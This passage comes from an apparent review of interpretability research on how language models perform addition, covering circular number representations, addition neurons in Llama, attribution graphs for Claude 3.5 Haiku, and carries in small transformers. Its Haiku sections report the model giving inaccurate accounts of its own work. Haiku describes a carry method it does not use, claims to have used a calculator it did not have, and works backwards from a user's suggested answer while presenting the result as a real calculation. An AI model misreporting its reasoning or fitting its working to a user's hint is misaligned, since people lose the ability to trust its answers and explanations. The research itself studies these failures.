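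Kumar and colleagues also tested whether each shape belonged to the quantity itself or came from a related one. They counted a shape as the quantity's own only if its advantage over a smooth curve grew after they removed the related quantities from the vectors. Only 19% of 1,330 shapes met this condition, and none of the shapes for carries or the answer's digits did. A circle that seems to represent the last digit of a sum may therefore be a by-product of other quantities in the same vector.

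They then removed the directions that each shape occupied. Averaged over the quantities they tested, this lowered addition accuracy by 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and 2.0 in Llama. Removing all of the probe's directions lowered it by 21.5, 15.5 and 6.3 points, so the shapes account for a smaller share of the effect in Llama. In all three models, removing the probe's directions did the most damage in the middle layers. In GPT-J, the damage peaked at layer 14, where Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition step begins. If the directions served only to write out the answer, removing them should have done the most damage in the last layers.

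Llama seems to use the circles despite its weaker results. When Juan and colleagues adjusted the Fourier features in two models to match a chosen number, Llama 3.1 8B made that number its top answer in 52% of cases, but Gemma 4 12B did so in only about 5%, which is close to chance. Feucht and colleagues have since traced the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark left open to 28 neurons in Llama that compute the sum separately for each period.

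## One addition mechanism for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a general procedure for adding small numbers to answer questions that involve addition indirectly, such as which month comes six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. They also traced much of the addition to a small group of neurons, giving more detail about a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J.

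Earlier work had suggested a different method. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent weekdays and months as points on circles. They tested models on 49 questions about weekdays and 144 about months, and concluded that the models use these circles to compute the answers. A 12-month circle would suit the Clock algorithm. Six months is half a turn, which takes August to February, so the model would never need the number 14. But GPT-2 also has such circles and does very poorly on the questions, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

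### Mistakes after December

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about every starting month, weekday and hour, with steps of up to two full cycles. They counted January and Monday as 1 and used the hours' own numbers. "Three months after November" therefore sums to 14, which is past the end of the year.

| Task | Questions | Overall accuracy | Sum within one cycle | Sum beyond one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
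| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

Even with steps of at most one cycle, most of the model's errors came from questions that went past the end. A model that rotated around the months should have no special trouble with these questions, because on a circle the step from December to January is like any other. Larger sums tend to involve longer steps, which are probably rarer in text, but the one-cycle limit excludes steps as long as "twenty months after".

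The model was much better at plain addition, correctly answering 97.2% of sums of two numbers from 1 to 100. It did poorly when asked directly for a remainder, as in "(a + b) mod 12".

### Where the two inputs meet

Feucht and colleagues first patched whole vectors to find where the model combines the month with the number of months. The number reaches the last position of the prompt by layer 15, and the month follows by about layer 18, where the answer also appears. By then the vector contains several pieces of information, so replacing the whole vector can't separate them.

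The researchers therefore used distributed alignment search, the method that Juan and colleagues applied to Gemma, to swap only the part of the vector that lies along a few learned directions:

new *h* = *h* + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*′ − *R*ᵀ*h*)

Here *h* is the vector we change in the prompt, *h*′ is the vector from another prompt, and the columns of *R* are the learned directions. For example, replacing the starting month in "six months after April" with the one from "two months after October" should change the answer from October to April, because April is six months after October.

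For each task, the researchers learned separate directions for the starting point, the step and the answer. They used 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 for testing. Each set had between 8 and 16 directions, out of 4,096 dimensions. At layer 18, swaps had the predicted effect this often:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Step, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
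| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points after the MLP in layer 18, so this MLP seems to combine the two inputs into a result. In plain addition, the two numbers were harder to separate even before this MLP, perhaps because the model had already begun to combine them.

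The researchers also probed for the circles of months, weekdays and hours. They found the circles at the starting point's own position throughout the model, but not reliably at the last position until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had begun to emerge. This late appearance alone is weak evidence against rotation around a 12-month circle, because the probes covered only the five directions in which the vectors varied most.

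### Swapping sums between tasks

A stronger test is to swap answers between tasks. If the model converts the month question to 8 + 6, its internal result should work in an ordinary sum, and vice versa. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer directions for the two tasks and swapped the vectors' positions along them. They had learned those directions from each task separately, without training on swaps between tasks.

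Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a month question should produce February, regardless of the original question. Swaps at layer 18 produced the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% on all three cyclic tasks.

The reverse swap tests whether the model keeps the full total. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so a mechanism that used only a 12-month circle would represent them identically. But when the researchers inserted the results into addition prompts, the model gave different numbers. It answered with the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 in more than 60% of cases. The swaps never raised the probability of a month's name.

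When Llama named the wrong month, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month. Llama gets "Twenty months after October" wrong. The sum is 10 + 20 = 30, and subtracting 24 months leaves 6, or June. Feucht and colleagues took the internal result from month questions that Llama answered incorrectly and inserted it into an addition prompt, which revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. They did not work out how Llama converts the sum to a month.

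The results for weekdays are harder to interpret. When the researchers moved weekday results into addition prompts, the numbers came out four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. A later steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers suggest that the model has no standard numbering for weekdays and don't claim to understand the one it uses.

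### Steering months with probes trained on sums

The swaps suggest that the tasks share a number, but they don't show how the model represents it. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition of numbers from 1 to 199, to read the sine and cosine of 2π(*a* + *b*)/*T* at the last position for every period *T* up to 150. The probes found clear signals at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. At longer periods, the signal was strong but spread over neighbouring values. The researchers chose 50 and 100 partly because these fit a base-10 number system, as Kantamneni and Tegmark had done with 100 for the helix.

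They then used these probes to change the model's answers about months. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so moving the circles to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. For a target sum *n*′, they moved the point on each circle to

(α*r* cos(2π*n*′/*T*), α*r* sin(2π*n*′/*T*))

where *r* is the point's original distance from the centre and α sets the strength of the change. On average, this shifted the model towards the intended answer in all four tasks. The probes had never seen a month, weekday or hour, so their success is good evidence that the tasks share a representation of the sum.

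The researchers used α = 10, which moves each point to ten times its original distance from the centre. Even then, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January", so other information in the model must also affect the answer. Several of the researchers work at Goodfire, whose summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, presents steering as proof that the model uses the circles. A footnote acknowledges that the intervention is unusually strong and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

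### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

To find the neurons that produce the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output lies along the answer directions. If *d* is the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream, its score is

ω = ‖*R*ᵀ*d*‖ / ‖*d*‖

A score of 1 means the whole vector lies along those directions, and 0 means none of it does. For addition, 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP (about 0.2% of them) scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. The same test selected 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

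The researchers then set the 28 neurons to zero. In a separate test, they kept these neurons and set all the others in that MLP to zero. The table gives accuracy for steps of up to one cycle, and for sums of numbers from 1 to 100:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in this MLP | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
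| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

These neurons also matter when the wording changes. For one rephrased weekday question, removing them cut accuracy from 95% to 50%.

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to addition, but they are only part of the circuit. Both tests left all the other layers intact, and the model still solved 24% of the sums without the 28 neurons. With only those neurons left in the MLP, most of the extra errors involved two large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons that help with size.

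The neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the period-10 cluster repeats its activity each time the sum rises by ten, and its output vector lies mainly in the plane of the period-10 circle. Different clusters' output vectors are at right angles to one another, so a neuron can change one circle without changing the others.

This structure is hard to explain as a simple table of stored sums. The 28 neurons can't provide a separate entry for each of the 10,000 pairs in the addition test, and their activity repeats, so many pairs share the same pattern. The swaps between tasks don't rule out a table, because they could have worked even if the model looked up 6 + 8 in memory and reused the result for months.

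Llama's neurons can also multiply information about the two inputs. For an incoming vector *h*, each neuron's activation is

activation = SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*)

where *g* and *u* are learned vectors and SiLU is a function that passes large positive values almost unchanged and suppresses large negative ones. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons use *g* mainly for one input and *u* mainly for the other. In one period-5 neuron, the first factor is active for hours that are multiples of 5, and the second for steps such as 1, 6 and 11.

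The Clock algorithm needs products of this kind, so Llama's extra multiplication could help with rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark thought it might instead lead Llama to other methods. The evidence is less clear for plain addition, where all 28 neurons respond to both numbers through both factors.

### Working through 18 + 4

For "four hours after 18:00", the model needs the sum 18 + 4 = 22. In the rotation account, it adds the two angles on each circle separately:

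| Period | Angle for 18 | Angle for 4 | Total angle | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, or 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396°, or 36° | 2 |

Feucht and colleagues plotted the neurons' outputs for this question. Within each of these four clusters, the output vectors added up to a vector that pointed towards the correct remainder.

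The individual vectors don't all have to point there. Suppose two equally active period-5 neurons have vectors pointing to 72° and 216°, the positions for remainders of 1 and 3. Their sum points to 144°, the position for 2, so together they favour 2 most strongly even though neither does alone.

The period-2 circle helps the model tell neighbouring numbers apart. Its cluster contains just two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When the researchers set both to zero in the months task, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

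These remainders alone can't determine a number's size. Both 14 and 24 are even, leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and end in 4, so they have the same position on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Yet 14 months leads to February and 24 to December. The period-20 circle separates 14 from 24, but not from 34. Adding circles with periods of 50 and 100 separates all the numbers below 100, but 14 and 114 still have the same position on every circle.

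When the researchers inserted the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose as well as that of 14. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in month questions because those questions never require it. Plain addition does require it, and the linear part of the helix could supply it.

### Do partial rules rule out an algorithm?

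The 28 neurons offer a way to test the argument that Llama has only a collection of partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. The neurons that matter most for arithmetic each respond to a simple numerical pattern.
2. These neurons apply unrelated rules, and each raises the scores of answers that fit its own pattern.
3. A robust algorithm would be a single coherent procedure and would not make the mistakes that the model makes.
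4. The model therefore uses a bag of heuristics instead of an algorithm.

The 28 neurons support the claim about simple patterns. Nikankin and colleagues' automated test would probably classify the even-sum neuron and many period-5 neurons as remainder rules, and some period-10 neurons as digit patterns.

The claim that the rules are unrelated fits the evidence much less well. Neurons in different clusters handle separate parts of the problem, but neurons within a cluster depend on one another to produce the right angle. Nikankin and colleagues did not test for this coordination in their ablations.

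Adding votes and adding vectors can be the same operation. In the example with vectors at 72° and 216°, suppose each neuron gives every remainder a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that remainder's position and the neuron's vector. The remainder 2 gets 0.31 from each neuron, for a total of 0.62. The remainders 1 and 3 each get 1 from one neuron and −0.81 from the other, for a total of 0.19. The vote therefore gives the same answer as the combined vector. The two descriptions conflict only if the rules are unrelated, and the 28 neurons are evidence that some rules are related.

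Llama's mistakes don't settle the question either. In many of the month questions it got wrong, it added correctly but then converted the sum to the wrong month. Plain addition can fail in a similar way when the model converts the result into a number token.

### How much of the model's arithmetic this explains

Nikankin and colleagues had already called earlier work on Fourier features "only a partial view". They argued that, across the four arithmetic operations, models also use many other features and heuristics, some of which rely on Fourier features. This objection is still reasonable. Feucht and colleagues studied one model, with sums no larger than 200, and didn't test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", or that ask for the distance between two dates.

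Other results for the closely related Llama 3 8B suggest that the 28 neurons do only part of the arithmetic. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for subtraction results between 150 and 180 doesn't fit neatly into any of the six clusters, because a neuron with a period of 100 would also be active between 50 and 80. Neurons like this could provide the information about size that the circles lack.

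The model may also use different neurons for different operations. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 neurons that best distinguish each digit's calculation in addition and subtraction. On average, the two operations shared only 19% of the units neurons, 9% of the tens neurons and 20% of the hundreds neurons. These are selective neurons rather than complete circuits, but the low overlap is a reason not to assume that the 28 addition neurons also handle subtraction.

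Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the Clock algorithm, which adds by rotation, could be one of several methods that a model combines, and that models of different sizes may learn different methods. Llama could therefore use coordinated neurons for remainders and more approximate rules for magnitude.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, goes further and calls the circuit that Feucht and colleagues found "a truly general and reliable algorithm". It argues that the model should handle unseen problems as long as it keeps using this circuit and the circuit controls its answers. The model reuses the circuit across four tasks, which supports the claim that the circuit is general within the tested range. But "truly general and reliable" is too strong for a mechanism tested only on small sums, in a model that gets a third of the month questions wrong.

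Some neural network researchers take the opposite view, that all of a network's computation consists of heuristics. They define heuristics broadly, as simple functions whose results can feed into further heuristics. By this definition, the 28 neurons are heuristics even if they jointly carry out a rotation. The advantage of this view is that researchers can study each small part without first finding a neat algorithm for the whole model.

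Almost any computation fits such a broad definition. A pocket calculator follows a procedure for addition, even though each of its logic gates applies a trivial rule. To make the view testable, its supporters would have to limit what counts as a heuristic, for example by restricting how many other heuristics it can depend on or how much information it can pass on.

The most direct test of rotation would be to turn one circle of one input and see whether the matching circle of the sum turns with it. Feucht and colleagues' swaps changed an input's whole value, and their steering changed several circles of the sum at once, so neither experiment did this. If the effect of turning one circle depended on the pair of numbers being added, separate rules would be a better explanation than rotation.

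## Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model's own account of it

Researchers need a model's weights to examine its internals, so almost all the evidence so far comes from open models. Anthropic has the weights of its own commercial models, and in March 2025 it published a detailed study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released five months earlier. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it seems to estimate the size of the sum and, separately, find the last digit from a stored fact about 6 and 9. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the column method taught in schools.

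### Tracing an answer through a replacement model

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated patterns, which makes its role hard to describe. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for Haiku's MLPs. It has 30 million features, artificial neurons that are usually inactive and often respond to one recognisable pattern.

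A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If *x*ₖ is the residual stream at layer *k*, the features' activations *f*ₖ and the reconstructed MLP output *y*ₗ at layer *l* are

*f*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ*x*ₖ)

*y*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ*f*₁ + *D*₂ₗ*f*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ*f*ₗ

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D*, and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises feature activity, so on average only 235 features are active at each token.

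These features and Haiku's own attention heads together form a replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at the values they had in Haiku and add error terms that make the output match exactly. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

influence = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

All the influences on a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can trace an answer back to the prompt in an attribution graph. They remove the graph's least influential parts, then group similar features by hand and name each group. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis about Haiku and test it by changing the same features in Haiku itself.

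### Two paths to 95

The researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it got every one right. For each feature they drew an operand plot, which shows its activity at the equals sign on the same kind of grid that Nikankin and colleagues used for neurons. The shape reveals what the feature responds to:

| The feature is active when | Shape in the operand plot |
|---|---|
| The second number ends in 9 | Straight lines, ten apart, parallel to one axis |
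| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Isolated points at regular intervals |
| The first number is near 36 and the second near 60 | A single patch |
| The sum ends in 5 | Diagonal lines, ten apart |
| The sum is near 92 | One diagonal band |

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these plots to explain the graph for 36+59. On one path, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates one for sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also identify a path of intermediate precision that helps with the estimate.

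It takes both the estimate and the last digit to select 95. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is only 3 away from 92, while 85 is 7 away. The estimate supplies the tens digit, so the model doesn't have to carry the 1. If the estimate were off by more than 5, the answer would be off by exactly 10, which is the most common kind of error in GPT-J.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of selected features' activations in Haiku, which suppresses them more strongly than setting them to zero:

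| Suppressed features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | 91 |
| "6 + 9" | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes did the opposite. This is hard to explain if Haiku retrieves 95 as a single stored item. The specific wrong answers are weaker evidence, and Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into them. Suppressing the 6 gave 98, which looks as if the last-digit path added 9 to itself, but by the same logic suppressing the 9 should have given 92, and it gave 91.

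### Why a lookup step may be necessary

Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "6 + 9" lookup-table features, and they offer a mathematical reason for them. Each transcoder feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature receives information about the two numbers separately, so that its input is

*I*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*)

Then for any such feature

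*I*(1, 4) + *I*(2, 3) = *I*(1, 3) + *I*(2, 4)

No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from separate information about the two numbers. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each number and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for 1+4 and 2+3 add up to the same amount as the totals for 1+3 and 2+4, because both pairs use the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, at least one of the other two totals must also exceed the threshold. The feature is therefore also active for 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

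A model can recognize a sum of 5 in two steps. One feature can detect the combination of 1 and 4, another can detect 2 and 3, and a later feature can add up their outputs. Ameisen and colleagues found this arrangement when they examined the weights between all the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from features such as "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

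Many of Haiku's features resemble the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B's neurons, but Haiku's features feed into one another in an orderly way. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "Graph of Heuristics" rather than a bag of them. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

### One stored fact in many contexts

The "6 + 9" feature is a memorised fact about last digits, not a stored answer to 36+59. It covers 200 of the 10,000 sums, including 16+29 and 79+46. A table for every pair of last digits, like the one used in column addition, needs only 100 entries. Haiku's last-digit path therefore combines recall with a procedure that applies the recalled fact to sums of any size within the tested range.

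The same feature is active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active when a measurement starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. In a financial table, it is active as the costs in a column rise from about $26,000 to about $35,000, in steps of nearly $9,000.

The most detailed example is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995. Lindsey and colleagues found that the graph for this citation shares five features with their arithmetic graphs. It also contains two groups of features related to journals, one for those founded around 1960 and one for those founded in years ending in 0.

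They then replaced the "6 + 9" feature with a "9 + 9" feature. Since 9 + 9 is 18, the year should end in 8, and Haiku changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. Swapping a feature gives stronger evidence than suppressing one, because the account predicts which wrong answer should appear. Feucht and colleagues' swaps between months and sums in Llama 3.1 8B support the same conclusion. The graph doesn't explain how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

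A model must also be able to use a sum within a longer calculation. Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, and the graph for this prompt contains features for 4 + 5. These features raise the score of 9, as they would in a plain sum. But other features indicate that a multiplication follows, and when these are active, the 4 + 5 features also activate a path that uses 9 as an intermediate result and leads to 27. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model reuses its lookup features this way more generally, although one graph is slim evidence for that.

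### How closely the replacement matches Haiku

The transcoder reconstructed Haiku's MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was about 11.5%, but the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. Adding error terms makes the outputs match for a single prompt, but what those terms contain is unexplained, and the two models may still reach the same output by different mechanisms.

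The graphs also leave out why attention heads attend to particular tokens, though they include the information that the heads move to the equals sign. This omission may matter little for "36+59=", which has few tokens to attend to, but it matters a great deal for multiple-choice questions, where the method finds only that the model copies the letter beside the correct option.

The intervention tests have their own weaknesses. The researchers kept attention fixed, which makes a direct connection in the graph almost certain to pass the test, so changes in Haiku's final answer are the most informative results. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers where a change had the largest effect.

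Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successful cases. The evidence for addition is broader than for most of their other examples because the operand plots cover every two-digit sum. The researchers also used the plots to correct their interpretation of a "6 + 9" feature. They had thought it detected sums ending in 5 because they had looked only at examples of ordinary text.

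### A table, or a circle seen in pieces?

Haiku's weights aren't public, so outside researchers have to look for the same mechanism in other models. The main dispute is whether the lookup table is in the language model itself or only in the transcoder.

In a review for the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not shapes. If a model adds last digits by rotating around a circle, a transcoder could represent that one operation as many separate features, each for a few combinations of digits.

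The review describes a similar problem in GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. Researchers at Goodfire found a transcoder feature that is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. Earlier work with other methods had found a less fragmented mechanism. According to the review, the feature's narrowness probably results from training transcoders to keep most features inactive.

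The swap from 1995 to 1998 fits both a table and a rotation, because adding 9 and 9 on a circle of ten digits also gives 8. Researchers could change the result of 6 + 9 in a real table without affecting 5 + 9 or 6 + 8, whereas in a rotation all three results depend on the same few directions, so changing one should disturb the others. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as largely complementary, but note that waves don't describe some of Haiku's important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

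Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided the problem by tracing a model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. They examined the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same 10,000 sums and found neurons that respond to the sum's last digit and to its tens digit, as some of Haiku's features do. Other neurons respond to the sum's remainder when divided by numbers other than 10. But the features they list all describe the sum, so the results confirm the later part of the Haiku account and not the lookup step.

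Llama may not need that step. Its neurons multiply two weighted totals, so the argument that no single unit can detect a sum doesn't apply to them. If *s* is *a* + *b*, for example, a neuron with the activation

SiLU(5.5 − *s*) × (*s* − 4.5)

is positive when *s* is 5 and negative for every other whole number. The example assumes that the model represents the size of both numbers very precisely, which probes suggest it doesn't, but a neuron could do something similar with a circle.

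Transcoder features can also be products of the transcoder's training. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the later layers, about half of the active features closely matched a single neuron. The remaining features varied between training runs, and their weights stayed close to their random starting values. In a test on addition, removing 87 transcoder features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and removing the neurons identified for addition lowered it to 23.6%.

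The features capture something that addition depends on, but ordinary neurons capture at least as much. Training a second transcoder on Haiku would help show whether the "6 + 9" feature reappears. Ameisen and colleagues found similar but less precise families of features in their 18-layer model, which got 98.6% of the sums right.

Another result from the Haiku study has been harder to repeat. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku chooses a rhyme before it begins a line of verse and stores the choice at the preceding line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing everything stored at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the finding applies, not a refutation. The addition result could have similar limits, since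 mechanisms may differ between a commercial model and much smaller ones.

### Haiku's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36+59 in a conversation, then asked how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same groups of features as in the bare sum, including the estimate and the lookup table.

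Haiku's explanation is partly right, since the model does seem to use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the explanation describes carrying and adding the tens separately, while the graph shows an estimate of the whole sum instead. The transcoder doesn't capture everything Haiku does, so it could have missed a carrying mechanism. Even so, the explanation leaves out the estimate, which the interventions suggest Haiku relies on.

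Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate learning processes. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights in whatever way improved its answers. Neither process requires the explanation to draw on the mechanism that produced the sum. The researchers traced how Haiku produced the answer, 95, but not how it produced the explanation, so their account of where the explanation came from is a plausible inference.

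*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares such mistaken explanations from models to those of participants in experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

Researchers still dispute whether language models have any special access to their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models often can't explain their internals without extra training. After that training, a model explained its own features better than other models did, including more capable ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers the less striking interpretation that a model already works with its own internal vectors, while another model must first learn to translate them. Barez and colleagues cite work in which models predicted their own temperature settings no better than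 those of other models.

A model's explanation can also be accurate without depending on the computation it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained models to report a signal inside the network. Ordinary training produced a "causal bypass", in which the reports didn't depend on the signal in the intended way. Changing the signal during training reduced this problem. A similar intervention could test explanations of arithmetic. If a model's account of 36+59 drew on its "6 + 9" feature, replacing that feature with "9 + 9" should change the account as well as the answer.

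### A square root and a cosine

Haiku's written working sometimes matches its internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues gave it a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph shows that Haiku found the square root of 64, as its working stated, and used the result to reach the answer.

The researchers then gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. Its response described using a calculator, though it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku appears to have guessed. The researchers can't rule out a computation that their method missed, and even a guess could reflect some knowledge, such as the fact that cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

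In a third version, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which leads to 4, but the true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians or 0.921 if it is in degrees. According to the graph, Haiku computed 4 ÷ 5 from the user's answer and presented the result as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made Haiku less likely to give 0.8.

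A further test supports this without relying on the replacement model. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, Haiku's working on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion. On the square-root problem, Haiku always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, whatever the user suggested. The graphs don't show why Haiku used the hint for the cosine, because that depends on its attention patterns.

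## Carries, long numbers and written working

Language models write an answer from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. The answer to 99999+0 begins with a 9, while the answer to 99999+1 is 100000 and begins with a 1. To get the first digit right, a model has to use the last digits it read. A rough estimate of the sum doesn't help, because the two answers differ by only 1, and neither does a rule that handles each column separately.

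Sums like this test how general a procedure is. Most of the experiments so far used numbers below 1,000, and some left out carries, so a model could do well on them with a method that fails on longer numbers.

### How far a carry can travel

When two numbers are added, a column whose digits sum to 8 or less never passes on a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does. A column whose digits sum to exactly 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. A carry can therefore travel a long way only through a run of columns that sum to 9, such as the four leftmost columns in 99999+1.

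Long runs of columns that add up to 9 are rare in random sums. Each column has a one in ten chance of adding up to 9, so the chance that three particular neighbouring columns all do so is one in a thousand. A network can fail on every sum with a long run and still get nearly all of a random test set right, which is why researchers test these sums separately.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a transformer with a single layer to add five-digit numbers, with each digit as its own token. It saw 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums and did well on most others, so it had not simply memorised the table. To produce a digit in the middle of the answer, it uses three attention heads, each looking at a different column:

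| Column | What the head finds out | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| The digit's own column | The last digit of the column's sum | 10 |
| The next column to the right | Whether it adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less | 3 |
| The column after that | Whether it adds up to 10 or more | 2 |

The results can combine in 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 ways. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised the right digit for each combination, though they did not test this. They did test the heads, by replacing the output of one head at a time with its average. On questions that need no carry, this raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 for the head for the digit's own column, but only to 0.08 for either of the other heads.

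The network fails where this account predicts it should. It can add 45+55, where the carry crosses one column whose digits sum to 9, but it is unreliable on 445+555, where the carry crosses two such columns. To write the leading 1 of 1000, it would have to use digits from three columns to the right. The network follows an orderly procedure that works for nearly all sums of this length but isn't fully general.

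A second layer helps, and *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes a two-layer network that adds four-digit numbers perfectly. Removing its final MLP made the network miss every carry at the position tested, and adding 1 to the wrong digits by hand corrected all of them. This is strong evidence that the MLP supplies the carry, because removing it caused one specific error rather than a variety of errors.

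Small transformers with two or three layers can also learn to add much longer numbers. Some get more than 99.99% of sums right at lengths of up to 13 digits, including sums where a carry passes through many columns, such as 555555555+444444448. Their training data contains far more of these sums than random sampling would produce. Attention heads sort columns into the three types described above, and later components combine the types to determine each carry. Each network handles only numbers of one fixed length.

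Other networks can go beyond the lengths they trained on. McLeish et al. (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, gave a transformer better information about each digit's position in its number. After training on 20-digit numbers, it got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right. Neither stored sums nor rules tied to particular ranges of numbers can explain this. This is good evidence that a transformer can learn a procedure for numbers of many lengths, although the experiment only tested numbers of up to 100 digits.

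### What pretrained models do with a carry

Models trained on ordinary text don't get such carefully chosen examples, and their accuracy on long numbers varies widely. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 leading models on sums of two numbers between 0 and 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits, and found accuracies from 73.8% to 99.8%.

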